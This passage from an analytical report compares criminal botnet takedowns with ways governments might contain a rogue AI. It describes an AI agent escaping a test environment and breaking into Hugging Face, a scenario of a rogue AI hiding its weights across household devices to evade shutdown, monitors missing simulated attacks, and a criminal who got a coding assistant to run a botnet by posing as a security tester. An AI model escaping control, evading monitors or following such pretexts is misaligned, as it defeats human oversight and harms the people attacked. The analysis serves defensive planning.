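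The table also includes two malware families that police targeted in November 2025: Rhadamanthys, which steals passwords, and VenomRAT, which gives criminals remote control of a computer.

| Service | Takedown | Arrests | Time until it reappeared | Later scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrickBot | October 2020 | unclear | never fully stopped | active in November 2021, a police target again in May 2025 | Riehle |
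| KV botnet, main cluster | winter of 2023–24 | none known | has not reappeared | largely defunct | Black Lotus Labs |
| KV botnet, JDY cluster | winter of 2023–24 | none known | never fully stopped | about 650 devices, later more than 1,500 | Black Lotus Labs |
| Lumma | May 2025 | none known | a few weeks | close to its former level by July 2025 | Cybersecurity Help |
| DanaBot | May 2025 | 16 people charged, alleged ringleaders still free | just under 6 months | no published count | ZeroFox |
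| Latrodectus | May 2025 | none known | 7 months or less | 370 servers, then 65 at most | Spamhaus |
| Rhadamanthys | November 2025 | none | unclear | 604 servers, then 65 at most | Spamhaus |
| VenomRAT | November 2025 | alleged developer | unclear | 185 servers, then 113 | Spamhaus |
| StealC | June 2026 | none known | 5 months or less | 102 servers seized in November 2026 | Otto |

The main KV cluster, CyberBunker and 23 of the booters clearly stayed down. The operators of two of those booters gave up openly, by putting their domains and source code up for sale or advertising for freelance programming work. The other operators left quietly, and some may have started again under names that the researchers didn't recognise. The people behind the KV cluster may also have moved to other hacked devices.

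### Why there is no overall rate

The table can't show how often disabled services return in general, because it contains cases that attracted attention. A malware family's return makes the news, but hardly anyone reports that a service is still offline two years later.

Even the booter study, which has excellent data, supports several return rates. After the first wave of takedowns, 52% of the booters returned, and after the second, 100% did. Across both waves, there were 36 returns from 59 takedowns, or 61%. But nine booters were in both waves. Counting each booter once, 27 of 50, or 54%, returned at least once.

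The result also depends on how long researchers keep watching. Emotet was inactive for nine and a half months before it came back, so a study that stopped after six months would have counted the takedown as a permanent success. Sality has been down for only three months, so it is too early to tell whether it will return.

Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as a return. DanaBot qualifies if one new version is enough, but perhaps not if a botnet has to regain half its old size. The count would depend on whether they track code or people, because operators can start again with a new program and strangers can reuse the old code.

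Finally, some services would have disappeared without police action. StealC infections had already fallen by more than 90% from their January peak when police acted in June 2026, according to SpyCloud's *Peers Held, StealC Didn't* (2026). Calculating a fair rate would require comparing disrupted services with similar ones that police left alone, and nobody has published such a comparison across many takedowns.

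### What the server counts can and can't show

Counting all known command-and-control servers might avoid these problems, since the count doesn't depend on who runs the servers or under what name. Spamhaus found 17,258 in the first half of 2025, 21,425 in the second half and 14,952 in the first half of 2026.

About a quarter of the increase in late 2025 came from Aisuru, which police didn't disrupt until March 2026. The increase is therefore weak evidence of whether earlier takedowns had worked, and it doesn't support the conclusion that takedowns failed in 2025 and worked in 2026.

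The 30% fall in 2026 is also hard to credit to the police. Latrodectus, Rhadamanthys and VenomRAT, which police had all targeted in 2025, account for only about 15% of the fall, and Aisuru accounts for another 7%.

More than a third of the fall came from Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing a company's defences that criminals also use to control hacked computers. The number of Cobalt Strike servers dropped from 3,451 to 1,110. Spamhaus doesn't know whether this was due to disruption or criminals changing their methods. Servers running Sliver, a free tool with the same purpose, rose by 1,104, so some criminals had probably switched.

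The measures conflict even for a single tool. The ITPro podcast episode *Can cyber group takedowns last?* credits a series of takedowns with cutting misuse of Cobalt Strike by 80%. But Spamhaus found more than 4,000 Cobalt Strike servers in the first half of 2025, more than for any other malware family.

Hosting companies may also have contributed to the fall in 2026. The number of new command-and-control servers fell by 61% at Alibaba and 66% at Tencent, both Chinese cloud companies. Better checks on customers could explain this, but so could the decline of Cobalt Strike if the two companies hosted many of its servers.

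Spamhaus' count is also incomplete. In June 2026, police and their partners acted against 296 servers associated with StealC and the loader Amadey, according to Proofpoint's *StealC You Later* (2026). Neither family appears in Spamhaus' top 20 for that half-year, although a family with 65 servers made the list. Some of the 296 may have served other purposes, but Spamhaus probably missed quite a few.

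Spamhaus's server counts help show where criminals rent servers, but they are a poor measure of whether takedowns last. An operator who replaces a seized server with a new one can push the count up, because Spamhaus then finds two servers instead of one. Criminals can also change the type of infrastructure they use. While the number of servers fell, the number of domain names linked to command and control rose from about 12,000 to 18,700 across the 20 most abused domain endings.

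### Do arrests make the difference?

In *Botnet Spotlight*, a Spamhaus article from January, Arnold (2026) repeated an old saying among people who fight online abuse, that takedowns without arrests only produce smarter criminals. He noted that Latrodectus had come back after its takedown, but thought VenomRAT would probably undergo a lasting decline because police had arrested its alleged developer.

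The pattern reversed over the next six months. VenomRAT stayed in the top 20, and its servers fell by 39%, not much more than the 30% fall across all malware. Latrodectus and Rhadamanthys dropped out of the top 20, even though no arrests are known in either case.

These results don't show that arrests are useless. Customers who already have a copy of VenomRAT may be able to run it without its developer, at least until antivirus programs catch up. SpyCloud was also still recording Rhadamanthys infections in the summer of 2026. Three malware families over six months are too few to test the idea properly.

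The booter study can't settle the question, because police both seized domains and arrested seven people during the first wave. Vu and colleagues are generally sceptical about arresting individuals in a market like this, where customers can switch to a competitor.

Arrests probably help most when a service can't run without the people arrested, as with CyberBunker. Arrests are less promising against malware that customers install on their own servers, because those servers keep running after the developer is arrested.

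### What happens when customers lose trust

StealC is the best example of a service that lost its customers. Its developer rented it out for about $300 a month, and each customer installed the control panel on their own server. The panel held the passwords and other data the customer had stolen.

In January 2026 the security company CyberArk disclosed a flaw in the StealC panel that had exposed details of the operation, including one of its customers. Proofpoint and IBM's security researchers found another flaw, which let an outsider plant a program on a customer's server. The developer fixed it in February, but Proofpoint saw evidence that one customer may already have used it to steal from others. Police later used this second flaw to search and seize StealC servers, presumably ones without the fix.

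StealC infected almost 14,000 computers on its busiest day in January. By late spring it was infecting only a few hundred a day. SpyCloud thinks the bad publicity probably drove customers away, but competition is equally plausible, since Vidar, a rival password stealer, had released a much-improved version the previous October.

This decline was already under way when the police acted in June. SpyCloud saw an average of 389 infections a day before the police action and 162 a day afterwards, with the most recent days in single digits. Infections with rival password stealers held steady over the same period, so a general slump in the market can't explain the drop. This is fairly good evidence that the takedown worked, although SpyCloud contributes to such operations and had less than two weeks of data after the announcement.

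But there were few infections left to prevent. SpyCloud estimated that the takedown had averted about 900 by 5 July, compared with roughly 420,000 StealC infections in the first half of the year. Criminals switched to Vidar and other programs, so the total number of stolen passwords did not fall.

StealC's operators lost customers but still rebuilt by November. Even so, driving customers away gives police and researchers another way to weaken a service whose operators they can't arrest. Publishing a flaw in criminal software needs no foreign court order, and SpyCloud argues that researchers should do it more often.

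This only works on services that have customers to lose. JDY's operators work for a state or with its backing, so they don't need strangers to trust them. Public exposure and the action against its sister cluster cut JDY to about 650 devices, but it later more than doubled in size.

### Operation Endgame and repeated action

Operation Endgame is the largest attempt so far to weaken criminals through repeated takedowns. It began in May 2024 with an action against five malware families, which Zscaler's *Operation Endgame 2.0* (2025) lists as SmokeLoader, IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot and Bumblebee. The second round, in May 2025, took down about 300 servers and targeted seven families, including DanaBot, Latrodectus and what remained of Qakbot and TrickBot.

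A third round followed in November 2025 against Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT and a botnet called Elysium. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports that in June 2026 police and prosecutors from eight countries disabled 326 servers used by StealC, Amadey and SocGholish, which spreads through fake browser updates. The fifth round, in November 2026, removed 235 servers. The gap between rounds has shrunk from a year to about five to seven months.

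The Dutch police say in *Operation Endgame* that the campaign has taken dozens of criminal networks offline since 2024. It is harder to establish how many stayed offline. The campaign targeted Bumblebee in its first round and again a year later. Proofpoint's researchers saw StealC install SmokeLoader on infected computers at least ten months after the first round, judging by the version of StealC they were tracking. Criminals were still using SmokeLoader, but these could have been old copies, so the finding doesn't prove that the original service was running again.

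New malware also replaces the old. CastleRAT, which gives attackers remote control of a computer, has been known only since 2025. By November 2026 it was the biggest target of the fifth round, accounting for 120 of the 235 servers.

The effect of repeated takedowns has been carefully measured only for booters, where the second wave had no clear effect on attacks. But that wave was much smaller than the first and mostly hit operators who had already rebuilt once. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators, or that it may take many more waves to disperse the rest. Two waves are too few to tell which explanation is right, but the first would give police little reason to continue, while the second would justify targeting the same operators far more often.

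Repeated takedowns have some advantages. Police can reuse what they learned in the previous round, as they probably did with StealC. The operators have to pay for new servers and explain another outage to their customers. Even a short interruption is more useful when it is well timed, and police often time actions against booters for December, when attacks on gamers usually increase.

Criminals also learn from each takedown. Booter services bought fewer of their domain names from American companies, and Lumma moved some of its domains to providers in Russia. If police keep seizing whatever is easiest to reach, a growing share of the surviving services will be hard to seize.

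So far, repeated takedowns seem able to keep a particular service small for months, but nobody has shown that they reduce cybercrime as a whole. StealC should soon provide better evidence, because it has lost its servers twice in five months and many of its customers had already left. If it returns to its January 2026 level within a year, even frequent takedowns would look like a weak substitute for catching the people who run it.

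## How far do the precedents apply to AI systems?

Botnet takedowns are a fairly good guide to how governments could reduce the number of rented or stolen servers running a rogue AI, but a poor guide to removing it completely. Police have seldom removed every copy of ordinary malware, and one leftover copy of a capable AI could do far more harm than a leftover copy of Emotet.

No government has publicly reported searching for an AI on hidden computers. The closest event so far was in July 2026, when an agent built on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes this as a loss of control. But the models presumably still ran on hardware that OpenAI controlled, so the company could stop them without having to find them first.

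| Feature | Botnet or criminal host | Rogue AI | Effect on a takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | any cheap server can give the orders | a large model needs a server full of AI processors | fewer places to search |
| Commands | most infected machines wait for orders | each copy may act alone | no command channel to capture |
| People | operators, resellers, customers | possibly nobody | no one to arrest, but no guilt to prove |
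| Leftovers | malware that usually needs an operator | weights that can restart the whole system | survivors matter more |
| Rebuilding | hours to months | unknown, possibly faster | less time between seizures |
| Stakes | mostly theft and disruption | possibly a catastrophe | more urgency, more risk of overreaction |

### What an AI needs to run

A botnet's control server can be any cheap rented machine, because it mostly passes on short messages. A computer that runs a large AI model has to hold the model's weights in fast memory. To estimate how much it needs, multiply the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) by the bytes that each one takes up. For a model with one trillion parameters at one byte each:

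1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1,000 GB

Nvidia's H200, a common AI processor, has 141 GB of memory. A server with eight of them has 1,128 GB, which is enough for the weights and leaves some room for the text the model is processing.

That is a realistic size. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. By August 2026, US officials and AI companies were debating whether to restrict such models, including Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The newest models may need more than one server of this kind.

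Developers can store each parameter in half a byte, which usually lowers quality but reduces the trillion-parameter model to 500 GB, or four processors. At that size per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters would need 15 GB and fit on a good gaming graphics card. One with 8 billion would need 4 GB and could run on many laptops. Even a very large model can run from a server's ordinary memory, without AI processors, but far more slowly.

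Hardware for a large model is also expensive. An eight-processor server costs about $210,000 a year if each processor rents for $3 an hour. Emotet's operators spent only a little more, about $250,000 a year, on their whole infrastructure. Qakbot's administrators may have earned about $28 million from ransoms in 18 months, enough to rent roughly 90 such servers for that period if they spent the money on nothing else. But each server can run many agents at once from one copy of the weights, so 90 servers could do a lot of work.

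### Easier to starve or harder to find?

The case for cutting off a rogue AI's computing power starts from the cost of running it. Botnet operators can take over any badly protected webcam, but only a few companies make advanced AI processors, and most of those processors sit in large data centres that use a lot of power. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that would stop working without a valid licence. Police have never had an equivalent for botnets, because hacked routers don't need such a licence to run.

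The think tank acknowledges two large gaps in the proposal. Existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to put the mechanism in every such chip. The mechanism also would not affect chips that companies have already installed without it.

On the other hand, a rogue AI could hide among lawful users of the same hardware. Five hundred of the servers described above would contain 4,000 of the world's millions of AI processors and draw about 5 megawatts, assuming 10 kilowatts per server. That is a small part of what one large data centre uses, so electricity use alone probably wouldn't reveal them if they were spread over many sites. The company renting out such a server might not be able to tell its user from any other paying customer. Most of MaxiDed's 394 suppliers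 didn't know they were renting machines to criminals.

Cutting off an AI's computing power stops it from working but doesn't delete it, because it can remain stored as a file. Storage is cheap, and a 1,000 GB file fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

Which side is right depends mostly on how large a model has to be to be dangerous. If it takes a trillion parameters, a rogue AI is probably easier to deprive of hardware than a botnet, provided that cloud companies check who rents their best machines. If a model that fits on a gaming computer is enough, a rogue AI could hide almost anywhere, and licensing data-centre chips wouldn't cover the machines it runs on. Small models keep improving, so cutting off hardware will probably become less effective over time.

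### How many copies would authorities have to find?

Suppose a rogue AI has 500 copies, and authorities find and disable each one with probability 0.99. The chance that they get all 500 is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

So authorities have only about a 0.7% chance of eliminating every copy of the AI, and on average five survive. But if the copies are equally powerful, authorities can expect to remove 99% of the AI's capacity.

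To have an even chance of finding all 500 copies, investigators would need about a 99.86% chance of finding each one. To have a 95% chance of finding them all, they would need a 99.99% chance for each. There is no good evidence that any takedown has achieved that rate, partly because investigators can't count machines that never contact them.

The chance of finding every copy depends heavily on how many there are. With the same 99% success rate per copy, authorities would have a 60% chance of finding all of 50 copies and a 90% chance of finding all of 10. Gruetzemacher expects a short, urgent phase after a capable AI gets loose, when it still depends on identifiable computers and has no backups elsewhere. Acting in that phase would be so valuable because there would be fewer copies to find, but the phase could easily end before a typical police investigation had properly begun.

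The calculation assumes that nobody makes new copies during the search and that finding one copy has no effect on the chance of finding another. In practice, the chances would probably be linked. If all the copies used the same cloud company, one set of customer records might expose them all. In the extreme case, authorities would have a 99% chance of finding all the copies and a 1% chance of finding none. The expected loss of capacity would still be 99%, but authorities would be likely to eliminate every copy.

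Assuming that every copy has equal capacity is also a simplification. Large clusters are easier to notice than single machines, so the surviving copies might be the smallest and slowest. Authorities would then remove more than 99% of the capacity.

In one respect, independent copies of an AI are an easier target than a botnet. Police who seize 95% of a botnet's relays may cut off only 60% of the infected machines, because each machine needs just one working address. Each independent AI copy depends on its own hardware, so removing 95% of equally powerful copies removes 95% of the capacity. But police cannot use the Emotet and Qakbot method, because there is no shared channel through which to send every copy a command to delete itself. Copies that coordinate have to communicate, and investigators may be able to trace or infiltrate those communications, as they have with peer-to-peer botnets.

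Whether the last 1% matters depends on what it can do. Five copies using stolen accounts to commit fraud would be a nuisance, because the harm would be roughly proportional to their number. They would matter much more if a single copy were enough for a catastrophic attack, for example by helping somebody make a biological weapon.

The surviving copies would also matter if they could multiply. Five copies would grow back to 500 in fewer than seven doublings. If they doubled every month and authorities carried out a sweep every five months, about as often as the recent rounds of Operation Endgame, the number of copies would grow 32-fold between sweeps. Each sweep would have to remove about 97% of them just to stop the total from rising. Removing 99% each time would shrink the total. Removing 90%, which might count as an excellent result against a botnet, would let it grow until the AI ran out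 of hardware or money.

### Contain it first, eliminate it later

In Gruetzemacher's framework, authorities deal with this problem by first cutting an AI off (containment), then eliminating it before they lift the cutoff (threat neutralisation). Containment can succeed while copies still exist.

He grades containment by how much it would disrupt everybody else:

- Class 0 covers targeted measures up to the isolation of a single data centre.
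- Class 1 includes shutting down computing clusters or whole cloud regions and cutting networks.
- Class 2 means an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as the power supply, which could endanger billions of people.

He argues that a government should move to a harsher class of measures only when the AI's damage is comparable to the damage those measures would cause. Most botnet takedowns resemble the mildest measures on this scale. Police have disconnected individual hosts and taken over networks of hacked machines, but they have never gone after a few criminals by closing a cloud region that thousands of lawful companies use. Past operations therefore offer little evidence about the harsher half of the scale.

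The Emotet operation followed the order in his framework, since police quarantined the malware three months before they deleted it. But investigators could see which infections remained because the quarantined machines reported to a police server, and a hidden AI copy might not report to anyone.

In Gruetzemacher's example of how this could go wrong, a rogue AI splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that follows the news. When the program detects that governments are relaxing their restrictions, it reassembles the AI across those devices. He concedes that the AI would run very slowly in this form, and it would first need access to many devices. Still, the scenario partly resembles Emotet's return, which began on computers where police had left another gang's malware in place.

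The only sure way he sees to prevent such a return is to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the networks and computers altogether. He thinks governments would be unlikely to do either unless the damage had been close to existential. More often, they would have to decide, without being certain, that it was safe to switch the systems back on. His paper does not cover how to detect and verify a loss of control, although governments would need verification to make that decision.

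### What if it has already spread worldwide?

Police methods require identifiable targets. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the US research organisation RAND, examines three measures the United States might take alone and at short notice if an AI had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat.

The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to expose the whole contiguous United States to a strong pulse. Nobody knows how well this would work. A windowless building with metal siding, like many data centres, would weaken the pulse about tenfold, so the most important targets might be among the best protected. Power grids would probably suffer badly, and other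 nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for the start of a war.

Another option is to shut down the internet. The US government could try to take over the 13 root servers of the system that translates domain names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that operate them have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could store the numerical addresses and connect without lookups. The government could also try to make the largest network companies stop announcing routes for internet traffic, but most of those companies are probably based abroad.

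Vermeer thinks it is impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet on any useful timescale. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. But private connections and satellites would remain, and people would have to coordinate the search for the AI without much of the internet.

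His last option is to fight the AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. It might have an advantage because its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather stolen machines. But to win, it might need so much independence that people could lose control of it as well. Vermeer thinks these tools look more promising than the other options, though highly speculative.

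Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. That is a good reason to act before an AI spreads, but it isn't evidence that more targeted action would fail. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and anything that would require lengthy negotiation with other countries. He expects local measures to be better whenever authorities can identify specific targets, and suggests that governments could respond together at local, regional and national level if they had planned beforehand. Such a response would resemble the Emotet operation much more than a global shutdown.

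### Nobody to arrest

Police could close CyberBunker for good partly because they could arrest its leaders, who were at dinner in a local restaurant. By definition, nobody controls a rogue AI, so there may be nobody whose arrest would stop it. The pressure that drove StealC's customers away wouldn't work either, because an AI that pursues its own goals doesn't need customers.

A rogue AI might still need human helpers. Someone could rent servers for it, knowingly or not, and a bulletproof host could accept its payments without asking who was behind them. Police can arrest these people and seize their equipment. A law against supplying a known rogue AI could work much like the sanctions that Dutch investigators used against Stark Industries' suspected partners.

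If there were no operator, authorities would also avoid the slow work of proving what somebody knew. In many countries, though, they would still need a legal basis for seizing computers outside a criminal case.

Threats of punishment deter some criminals, and Gruetzemacher thinks something similar could apply to AI systems. If societies prepared well enough to survive drastic containment measures, their threats to use those measures would be more credible, and an AI planning a takeover would be less certain that it could succeed. This assumes the AI weighs its chances carefully. He also points out that a system expecting its developers to replace it soon might take large risks anyway. The botnet cases can't test the idea because all the operators were human.

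### Moving a botnet in six minutes

AI is already helping criminals move their servers. *Six Minutes to Compromise*, a report by the security company Trend Micro's TrendAI unit, is based on 200 session logs from March and April 2026. The logs show a criminal running a botnet through a Google Gemini coding tool. He typed instructions in Russian, and the AI wrote the code, ran the commands and fixed most of the problems.

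On 23 March he told the AI to study notes about moving the botnet's command-and-control server. Six minutes later a new server was running. But when he returned from a break about an hour and a half later, none of the infected computers had connected to it. The AI found that traffic was going to both the old server and the new one. He switched off the old one, and by 15:22, two hours and 40 minutes after he started, every infected computer had reconnected.

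Only eight computers were infected, all in a dental clinic. The operator also changed servers voluntarily. He still had his old server and apparently controlled the web address that the infected computers were contacting. After a takeover like Emotet's, those computers would have been connecting to police servers, and he could not have regained control of them by setting up new servers of his own.

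The speed also has a precedent. In 2023, operators of seized booter sites typically needed about two hours to get from a new domain name to a working site. The AI reduced the skill required. It did all the coding and about 90% of the troubleshooting, and the instructions for rebuilding the operation fit into three text files totaling about five kilobytes. Anyone with those files and an AI that will follow them could repeat the process. TrendAI therefore advises defenders to combine server seizures with network blocking and to watch for infected machines trying to reconnect.

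According to the logs, the criminal persuaded the AI to help with the botnet by claiming to be an authorised security tester. It still refused to write a program that would spread by itself through a network, and he moved on to something else. A company that runs an AI model can add such limits and close abusive accounts, but it can't do either when someone runs an open-weight model on their own machine.

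A rogue AI would have to move more data than this criminal did. Five kilobytes transfer almost instantly, while 1,000 GB of weights take more than two hours at one gigabit per second, and four or five days over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Network operators might notice a transfer of that size. But an AI that had already placed copies elsewhere would only need to start them, so how quickly it could resume running after a seizure would depend largely on how well it had prepared.

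### Would governments act faster in an emergency?

Governments would presumably assign more staff to a case involving a dangerous AI, and make legal decisions faster, than they did in any of the botnet cases. They might also get help from countries that tolerate cybercriminals who rob foreigners, because those countries would have much less reason to shelter an AI that threatened their own power stations.

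*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four crisis exercises at RAND that suggest urgency isn't enough. In all, 50 people, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior security advisers. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

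The participants' plans depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks, and they could hardly do both. A wrong guess in a botnet investigation may waste months of police work, but wrongly blaming China for a rogue AI's attack could turn the most important partner into an enemy.

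They did find some measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that might be compromised, strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they thought the US government had little ability to carry out targeted shutdowns. It would need help from the companies that make and operate the equipment, some of them foreign, and nobody had written a plan for this.

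Many participants thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence about real incidents, because the designers had decided in advance that the AI would be everywhere by the second round, and each session lasted only two hours. The exercises are more useful for showing what officials would want to have ready. They are also not fully independent of the other RAND work, since Vermeer is one of the report's four authors.

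Botnet investigations show that preparation can shorten the response. Before the Emotet takedown, governments agreed on a strategy and on how to share data. They could do the same for rogue AI systems, even though they don't know which computers they would have to disconnect.

### Automatic brakes and federal orders

The Hugging Face incident led to new plans at OpenAI and in the US Congress. Both mainly cover AI systems that a known company still operates, which are much easier to shut down than a botnet.

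OpenAI paused AI training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It also introduced monitoring tools that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity during training or testing. If staff can't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they must pause the run. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Axios reports that the company's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would presumably remove staff from the decision.

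An hour from detection to pause is much faster than any police operation. OpenAI can act this quickly because it controls all the systems involved, much as the Dutch hosting company could disconnect 17 million infected devices by switching off its own customer's servers. The rule also sensibly defaults to a pause when there is doubt. Gruetzemacher recommends this default for "circuit breakers", automatic cutoffs like those that halt trading when share prices collapse. He thinks they suit accidents best, because an AI deliberately resisting control can adapt to them.

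An automatic brake can't stop an attack that the monitoring misses. OpenAI's monitor reads the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, and researchers at Anthropic, a rival company, have shown that this text doesn't always reflect what a model is doing. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told Fortune that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it. Anthropic's own monitoring has had large gaps. In tests it reported for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, the monitor was tested on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. It caught eight of them every time and missed 20 every time.

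On 23 July 2026, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their models, cut off users and shut the whole system down. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things, but would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

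Under the bill, the company would have to obey an order while it appealed, and defying one could cost it up to $20 million a day. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and records. Investigators need such evidence, as they did in the CyberBunker case, but keeping the weights means that a shutdown wouldn't destroy the AI.

The incidents that count include a model sabotaging a shutdown, hiding abilities from a monitoring system, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended behaviour also counts if it kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Companies would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it. That may be reasonable for an investigation, but it is far too long if an AI is copying itself. The secretary also can't order a shutdown over an incident that nobody has reported or detected.

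The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million. It might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes structured testing, and the breach began in a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The government could reply that an attack on a real company was no longer part of the test, but the bill might still not apply because the model was unreleased.

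A larger gap is that the order goes to the company, which can't switch off a copy that has moved from its servers to a rented machine abroad. A cloud provider that unknowingly hosted the copy would probably fall outside the bill too, since it wouldn't be offering that AI to customers or earning $500 million from it. DW notes that even for systems within its scope, the bill relies on the cooperation of private companies. This reliance is less of a weakness than it would be with a bulletproof host, because a large AI company has an address, assets and a reputation to protect.

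In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the term ended. Otherwise it will have to be reintroduced in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. President Trump said before the election that he would veto Democratic legislation, but AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties often agree (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

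Even if the bill passed, it would not affect open-weight models. Lieu said in August that they were "a difficult problem", because people can change a model however they like once they have downloaded it. No company can recall those copies. To stop a copy, authorities would have to find the computer running it and get the owner, the hosting company or the local police to switch it off.
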